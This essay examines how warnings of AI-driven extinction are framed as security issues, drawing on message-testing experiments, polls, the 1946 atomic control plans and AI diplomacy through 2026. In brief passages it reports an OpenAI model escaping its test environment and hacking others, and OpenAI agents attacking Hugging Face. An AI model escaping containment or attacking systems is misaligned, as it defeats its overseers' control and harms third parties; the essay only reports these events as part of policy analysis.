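| Speaker | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| Thing to be protected | Everyone | The United States and other democracies |
| Claimed threat | A superintelligence that nobody can control | An authoritarian government that gets superintelligence first |
| Audience | All governments, above all those of the United States and China | Officials and voters in the United States |
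| Exceptional measures | An internationally inspected halt, potentially for decades | A faster American programme with tighter secrecy |

The two arguments also depend on different predictions. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful than the Institute that a leading democracy could keep control. If the Institute is right, an American system would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one, and someone who cared only about the United States would still want a worldwide halt.

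Roussel and colleagues rely on this possibility in their argument for a moratorium. They cite American polls from 2023 as signs that fear of losing control was growing. In those polls, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause. However, the polls measured the public's fears, and it is governments that decide whether to adopt a moratorium.

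In Washington, politicians often make the national argument without mentioning extinction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they use the race with China as a reason for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the United States should outrace China in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same article argues that the idea of a race has reduced international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that if you "attach the word China to anything", then "you can get it done". People who warn of a risk to all humanity therefore have to compete with an argument that already gets results in Washington.

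### Sears on security for humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, hoped to use the language of security for humanity's benefit. In *Existential Security* (2020), he kept the idea of security as protection from threats to survival, but made humankind what must be protected. He thought a national security approach could make such threats worse. For instance, a state that builds more nuclear weapons to protect itself adds to the danger for everyone.

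Sears also changed the other parts of the framework. The dangers are those that people have created. States would respond with mutual restraint and preparations to withstand a disaster, working through global institutions as well as on their own. They would also plan across generations, which few defence ministries do.

Sears finished a doctoral dissertation on why states seldom behave in this way soon before he died in March 2023. Its abstract appears in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*. He argued that no world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether a macrosecuritisation succeeds. Their leaders may reach a consensus if they come to see a technology mainly as a threat to humanity, but if they see it mainly as a national security matter, rivalry takes over and, in his words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

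Sears named three conditions that influence which view prevails:

- **The distribution of power among states.** A government that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to worry about giving up a weapon.
- **Domestic groups.** Generals, scientists and companies compete to persuade the government, and some of them want the technology built.
- **Leaders' own beliefs.** A president may or may not think the danger is real.

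He applied the theory to three cases: atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. In another paper he assessed eight leading states and found that only China, Russia and the United States had capabilities that could threaten humanity's existence. He suggested that these three therefore have a greater responsibility than other states. A threat to all of humanity may create special duties for three governments, even though calling it existential suggests that everyone must act.

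The three conditions are plausible, but three cases cannot show how much each one matters. The reasoning also becomes circular if historians infer from leaders' failure to agree that they thought in national terms. A leader who has already decided to race will also talk about rivals as a result of that decision. To support Sears's theory, historians need records of what leaders believed before they chose.

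### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry admired Sears's work but doubted that one can replace the nation with humanity and leave the rest of the theory unchanged. They made three main criticisms.

Calling a risk existential presents it as a threat to humanity, but people have disagreed violently about who belongs to humanity, and colonial powers excluded those they called savages. Treating everyone as a single endangered species can also hide that some countries create most of the danger while others are more exposed to it.

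Another criticism was that Sears treated risks as if they were threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later, like a published method for making a virus. Threats are limited in number, but almost any research could contribute to some future harm. If every such risk justifies emergency measures, there is no obvious limit to their use.

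Hobson and Corry drew the last criticism from history. The language of national security took hold around 1940 and was tied to sovereign states, secrecy and enemies. They feared that people who apply it to the planet will bring the same habits, and will assume without saying so that there is, or should be, something like a world state. Whoever decides what humanity is and how to save it would hold a sovereign's power, and the interests of the strongest states could then be treated as everyone's.

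These criticisms are convincing about what could go wrong, but Hobson and Corry do not offer another way to deal with a technology that could kill everyone. Without appeals to humanity, the main alternative would be national security, which they distrust at least as much. Their criticism is more useful as a test for particular proposals. A treaty that names the activities it forbids and lets weaker states inspect stronger ones passes that test more easily than one that gives a few governments a general power to protect the species.

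China's example offers some support for their concern about power. Vuori quotes Xi Jinping as saying in 2021 that "no global problem can be solved by any one country alone", and Xi's government promotes a "community of a shared future for humankind". Vuori argues that such language helps China keep a consistent picture of itself as a moral power while its position among the major powers changes. As China has used this language, its armed forces have also taken on a wider role, and they now protect its interests abroad from dangers such as terrorism and piracy. When Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, spoke of "existential security issues", he meant dangers to China itself. After 2001 China also presented separatists in Xinjiang as part of the global terrorist threat, which helped it justify repression there.

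Chinese leaders may still be sincere about global dangers, since a government can seek status and safety together. The United States also used the war on terror for its own purposes. Vuori adds, however, that groups without an army can use the language of humanity against powerful states, as opponents of nuclear weapons have done to challenge what states claim as sovereign rights.

### What the experiments found

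Much of this dispute assumes that warnings of extinction have a strong effect on people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that such warnings draw attention away from problems AI is already causing. In three online experiments in 2024, some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a danger to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. "Not significant" means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would probably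 have seemed to succeed by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (narrowly not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

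The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 was about 7% of the scale's range, and the effect was not significant in the third experiment, which used a scale of 1 to 10 for the same question. Only one result, the fall of 0.42, suggested distraction, and it did not recur. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

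These experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament has limited time for debate and a research funder has a limited budget.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on how 1,200 Americans responded to messages with different emotional appeals. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Support for regulation seemed to depend more on whether people thought the rules would work. Researchers can randomise which message a person reads but not how afraid the person feels, so the link between fear and support for a pause may exist because people who already wanted one were more likely to feel afraid.

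Campaigners have found that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were more receptive, existential risk came fourth.

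This method ranks messages against one another. Everyone in the test received a message, so the ranking does not show that the least popular message has no effect. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also distort a theme's average, as happened with mental health. The result is still useful to a campaign choosing what to put on a poster.

Newer research suggests that the order of the arguments may matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The most effective case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophe. The groups were small and run by a consultancy,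 so the finding only suggests that order affects persuasion and does not measure how much.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, describes the closest test of support for a treaty, an American experiment published in 2019. All participants read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a call to stay ahead of China, others a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to the good of all people. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by a reported 27%. The messages otherwise did little to change people's views. Hawking's had no detectable effect on support for military spending, and none of the messages clearly raised support for co-operation with China.

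### What public opinion shows about governments

Polls in 2026 found large American majorities for AI safety rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Every version of the question mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control when describing the standards, so the poll does not show whether mentioning these dangers raised support.

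Answers depend on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares reactions to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, but about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

People can also support safety and rivalry at the same time. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view that AI is a race for dominance. Politicians can therefore cite a poll in support of either policy. In the 2019 experiment,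 support for military investment and support for co-operation with China were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people presumably saw no conflict between them.

The best international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety before innovation than one that did the reverse. Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as strong. In the two countries that matter most, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

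People who thought AI was riskier preferred safety more strongly. People who already favoured giving up some sovereignty to solve global problems were more supportive of international rules. A campaign that only makes people more afraid of AI might therefore increase demand for regulation at home without creating much demand for a treaty.

Surveys are a poor guide to what a state will do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that American policy, which favours innovation and self-regulation, conflicts with what Americans say they want. One reason may be that few voters care strongly enough. In a 2025 survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues, about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists have more influence over it. Polls are more useful for judging what a government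 could do without losing an election. On the polling evidence, the American public would probably accept strict safety rules for AI if a president wanted them.

### Objections to talking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss such warnings. Some critics also fear that people who accept the warnings may decide nothing can be done and give up. The Oxford results suggest a partial answer, since people were more willing to support regulation when they thought it would work. A warning should therefore come with a measure that could plausibly help. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, shows that frightening messages can increase public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War, whereas nobody remembers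 an AI catastrophe.

The worry about emergency powers is more serious, because it applies even if the warning is true. Bostrom himself expected people to exploit claims about existential risk. Advocates can reply that governments can deal with a grave danger through normal politics. A parliament can debate a licensing law for AI, courts can review it, and the law can expire unless the parliament renews it. This works if there is time, as there seems to be for mirror life, but it is less reassuring if officials believe they have only weeks. Emergency powers also tend to last, because ministers don't want to be blamed for giving them up just before a disaster.

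Others object that talk of extinction neglects people who are suffering now. In a 2023 editorial, to which *Big bang, low bar* responds, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from problems such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries decide which dangers matter most, while disinformation already does damage in places such as Kenya.

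Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the claim that ordinary readers are distracted. Some measures also help with both kinds of harm. A duty to report AI incidents, for example, would reveal frauds as well as signs that a system had resisted control. The complaint from poorer countries needs a different answer, because they might be burdened by restrictions without having had much say in them. Extinction would kill Kenyans too, but they could reasonably ask for a share in the decisions and for help with their current problems.

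If scientists predict the end of the world and it does not come, people may trust them less and ignore the next warning. This concern is reasonable because the Oxford study found that credibility was important in raising people's sense of risk. However, there appears to be no direct research on how a failed warning of extinction affects trust.

A warning can be justified even if the disaster never happens. Suppose scientists warn of ten independent catastrophes, each with a 5% probability. If every estimate is correct, there is about a 60% chance that none will occur (0.95¹⁰). The public may then remember ten false alarms, particularly if journalists leave out the probabilities.

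Warnings that nobody can check are harder to defend. Marcus Williams's three-year forecast, for example, applied only if governments did not intervene. If the three years pass safely after governments introduce a few rules, he can say the rules helped and his critics can say he was wrong. Scientists would protect their credibility better by stating in advance which test results or events would make them lower their estimates.

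### Arguing from ordinary risk management

A government could avoid most of these problems by not calling the risk existential. It could regulate AI or virus research as it does aviation and chemical plants, with licences, inspections, accident reports and insurance. Officials would not need to agree that extinction is possible, because smaller disasters would justify most of the same rules. Shulman and Thornley argue for pandemic defences on this basis. Voters also seem comfortable with this approach, since many in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to a ban.

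Hobson and Corry's distinction between risks and threats gives another reason to prefer this approach. Officials who regard a danger as a risk can use routine rules to reduce the conditions that make it possible, without looking for an enemy or suspending normal politics. However, Hobson and Corry also warn that routine measures against risk can spread into everyday life. A permanent system for monitoring DNA orders might restrict more people than a short emergency would.

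Ordinary risk management is weak against existential risks mainly because it relies on learning from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and changed the rules, but nobody could count on doing the same with mirror life.

A government can argue for licensing AI developers and screening DNA orders without mentioning extinction, and would probably win more support that way. But the full case for permanently banning mirror life, before anyone has made it or any accident has happened, depends on the claim that the first accident might do harm that humanity could not recover from. Officials who want such a ban have to explain why, and they can do so while asking for only an ordinary law.

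## What states did when warned about nuclear weapons and AI

Scientists have warned governments of a threat to human survival at least twice, about nuclear weapons from 1945 and about AI from 2023. Both times, senior officials repeated the warning in public. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. No government has yet made a comparable offer about AI.

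### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

The first warnings came from physicists who had worked on the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck told the American government that its monopoly could not last and that an arms race would follow. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons.

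The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had already appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a policy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious solution of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, because nuclear power and nuclear weapons need the same materials and many of the same plants. If states could own the plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with them.

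The consultants proposed international ownership instead:

1. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.
2. States and companies could carry out safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors.
3. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would break the rules, whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it.
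4. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

The Authority would also do research, so that its staff would know as much as anyone trying to deceive them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document is usually known, acknowledges that control would speed up the end of the American monopoly, because the Authority would need American knowledge and eventually some American plants. The consultants thought the monopoly would disappear anyway.

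### The dispute over the veto and the order of steps

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept most of the ownership scheme but added punishments for violators, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative five days later.

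| Issue | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials and plants | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| Enforcement | Punishments that no state can veto | National criminal laws, with the Security Council veto unchanged |
| Order of steps | Controls begin first, and the United States gives up its bombs later | States destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

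The American and Soviet plans put the steps in different orders, and each order would have exposed one side if the agreement had collapsed halfway. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and halted its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Even if both sides had acted at the same time, they would have remained unequal, because the United States would still have known how to make more bombs.

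On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and in June 1948 a Soviet veto stopped the Security Council from endorsing it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Some historians blame Baruch's changes. Acheson thought the clause on punishment was pointless, because only war could punish a great power that broke the treaty, and no veto would prevent a war. On this account, Baruch insulted the Soviet government for no practical gain. But this doesn't explain why Gromyko also attacked international ownership, which the consultants had proposed. In 1947 he called it interference in the Soviet economy, although his government was by then willing to accept periodic inspections of declared sites.

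Others think no terms would have succeeded, because Stalin had already ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. A government can start a weapons programme and later trade it away, so the order alone does not prove that Stalin would have refused every offer. But international ownership would have required him to let foreign officials run plants inside a closed dictatorship, and there is little sign that he considered it.

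A third explanation puts more of the blame on the United States. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm themselves. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. These facts show that it wanted to keep its advantage for as long as it could, but not that its offer was a sham.

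These explanations are compatible, and more than one of them may have been sufficient to cause the failure. The Soviet rejection of ownership is the best evidence that removing the veto clause would not have been enough to secure agreement. It also fits Sears's theory that warnings to humanity fail when leaders see a technology mainly as a matter of national rivalry. Both governments described the bomb as a danger to the world, but each asked the other to accept the greater risk in removing that danger.

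### Whether deterrence became a habit

Rivalry in the 1940s only partly explains why nuclear states keep their weapons eighty years later. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, offers a psychological explanation. He asks why states that say they keep nuclear weapons to survive rely on deterrence, which involves accepting some risk of a war that would destroy them. Leaders know about this risk. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", yet both countries kept their arsenals.

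Lewis-Jones concludes that survival cannot be the real motive. He argues that states seek "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, which they get from familiar routines and familiar enemies. Rivalry can therefore be comforting even when it is physically dangerous. A state that has thought of itself as a nuclear power for decades would have to give up part of its identity to disarm. NATO has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

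His conclusion does not follow from the puzzle alone. A government that cares only about survival might keep its weapons because it thinks disarming would be even more dangerous, particularly if a rival could hide a few bombs. Deterrence would then be a bad situation that no state can safely leave on its own. Identity also explains little about 1946, when the United States had only about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. It better explains why governments later made so little effort to escape deterrence.

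South Africa's disarmament offers some evidence for explanations based on identity and on security. The country dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, as apartheid was ending and its leaders wanted it to be accepted abroad. They also had less to fear, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending.

Defenders of deterrence can point out that no nuclear war has happened, which is good evidence against a very high annual risk but not against one that would be intolerable over centuries. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test, there would still have been about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one (0.99<sup>77</sup>). At 3% a year, the chance would have been about 10%. Lewis-Jones cites scholars who attribute much of the absence of nuclear war to luck, and describes a war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen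 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange, though the outcome of a game depends on its players and rules.

Scholars who accept the warning also disagree about the remedy. Campbell Craig thinks only a world state with a monopoly on major weapons would be enough, while Daniel Deudney prefers deep arms control and thinks states are far more likely to accept it. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to adopt "common security", in which they seek safety with their rivals rather than against them. He accepts that this will work only if states see humanity's survival as part of their own national interest. This seriously limits his proposal, because Baruch had already appealed to national survival and failed.

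### The controls that states did accept

States eventually accepted unequal controls on nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons for the time being. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

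President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade. Nine have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which reduced their reasons to build their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states have since accepted broader inspections.

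The United States and Russia limited their arsenals through agreements with each other. The last of these, New START, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but expired in February 2026. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Even these smaller arsenals could cause a global catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people might starve after a full war between the United States and Russia, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

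Biological weapons led to a simpler treaty. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and expected to gain little from biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapon for everyone, and no nuclear treaty has done that for the great powers. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

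The Biological Weapons Convention is broader than the Non-Proliferation Treaty but much easier to cheat on. Governments could agree to it quickly because they did not greatly value the weapons they were giving up and the treaty included no verification. But they value advanced AI highly and distrust their rivals too much to accept a treaty on it without verification.

### What governments said about AI in 2023

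In March 2023, AI researchers and others signed an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the developers refused. In May, leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They asked for no particular measure, so officials could easily agree with them. Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September, and Oliver Dowden repeated its central claim at the UN nine days later.

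Britain then held a summit at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction. They agreed to study the dangers together and to meet again, but not to limit what anybody could build. The week before, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had accepted that humanity might, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI. But he was reluctant to regulate it, and asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

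Britain and the United States created institutes to test advanced models. The institutes gave officials some of the knowledge Sunak said they lacked, but had no power to stop a release. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Britain complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and neglected national security, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of safety. Both governments later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

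### The rules and institutions of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the benefits and risks of non-military AI, and it may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its role is closer to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than to that of the international atomic authority proposed in 1946. A month later the American official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

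The warnings became more urgent in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, a US senator opened an investigation, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. Like the scientists of 1945, they were warning about technology they had helped build, but the scientists worked for a government, while Altman and Amodei run private companies that continue to compete. The Council did not have to decide anything after hearing them.

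Six days later, Amodei's company and five others signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Binding rules have come mostly from the European Union and from American states. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply. It proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the proposal. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, on uses such as recruitment and credit, to December 2027 and August 2028,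 according to the National Law Review. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would help European firms compete.

California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition covers human extinction, but also disasters more than a hundred million times smaller. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies.

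The table compares these measures with two understandings between the United States and China in autumn 2026.

| Measure | Does it bind? | What harm does it address? | Does it depend on other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Harm up to "catastrophic", with no mention of extinction | Yes, for shared research |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No, their findings are advisory | All risks of non-military AI | Yes, because governments must use the findings |
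| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, with fines | Many harms, including loss of control | No, it covers anyone selling in the EU |
| California and New York laws | Yes, New York's from 2027 | Catastrophes far smaller than extinction | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Weak controls inside companies | No |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | No published duty to report | "Serious" incidents, so far undefined | Yes, entirely |
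| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No written text | Major military action without a human decision | Yes |

The enforceable measures can all work without Chinese co-operation, because each regulates either access to a market or companies under a court's jurisdiction. They fit within ordinary risk management, and none limits how capable an AI system may become.

### Talks between the United States and China

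American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but the next US administration did not resume the talks until 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in May to restart them, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first round took place in September, as part of tariff negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce official who described the follow-up work as part of the trade talks too.

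On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's American name does not mean that the leaders had agreed on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

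*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warned that without shared criteria a government might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A warning channel is still worth having, because it can prevent that mistake without requiring either side to trust the other's promises about development.

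The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out a wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. Sharing test methods would help a cautious government but would not oblige any government to act on the results.

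Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Chinese state media, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The understanding goes further than the one between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor it. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

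The promised exchange between officials was separate from the leaders' meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's article for the Chinese news site Caixin still described the round as due that month. No result had been published by then, so it is uncertain whether the round took place on time. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks closer to actual restraint.

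### Why governments have not slowed development

The American government's main reason for its reluctance to add AI safeguards is rivalry. In September Trump agreed to the alert channel but hesitated to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he considers "almost completely good" but in need of watching. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues more specifically that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks.

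A lead can help defend against attacks of that kind, because better systems can find and repair weaknesses first. It protects much less against losing control of the leading system itself, which is the danger the extinction warnings are about. Bessent's reason addresses only the first danger. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. This was an attempt to stay ahead rather than an offer to slow down together, though it may slow Chinese development.

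China's government has not publicly explained why it doesn't slow its AI development. When asked whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide, its foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel and that governance should be fair to all countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position is reasonable for a country that doesn't want rivals to write the rules, but it also postpones any binding limit on China, because the United States rejects UN control.

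Some American politicians want to go much further. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The demand has moved from open letters into the legislature, although one member's call is not policy.

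### How much two cases can establish

The nuclear case shows that states can fail to give up a dangerous technology even after their leaders accept the warning. Truman's government accepted it and designed a serious plan, but could not reach agreement. The AI record so far points the same way, but it is weaker evidence because the technology and the negotiations are both unfinished. Three years after Hiroshima there was no agreement on nuclear weapons either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took another two decades, and governments may have less time than that to agree on AI.

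Two cases cannot show how often such warnings fail. Both involve the United States and one main rival, and people study them because the danger remained. Warnings about the ozone layer did lead states to agree to protect it, although that threat was less severe and the remedy was cheaper. The two cases also cannot isolate a cause, because distrust, the value of the technology and the difficulty of inspection were present in both.

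The nuclear and AI cases differ in ways that matter when using one to predict the other. In 1946 a single government owned every bomb and could have destroyed them all. Private companies now own most advanced AI systems, several countries can build them, and no city has been destroyed to show what the technology can do. But neither the United States nor China has a monopoly to surrender, so an agreement to slow down might be less lopsided than the one Baruch offered. Nobody knows whether either government would accept such an agreement, because neither has publicly proposed one.
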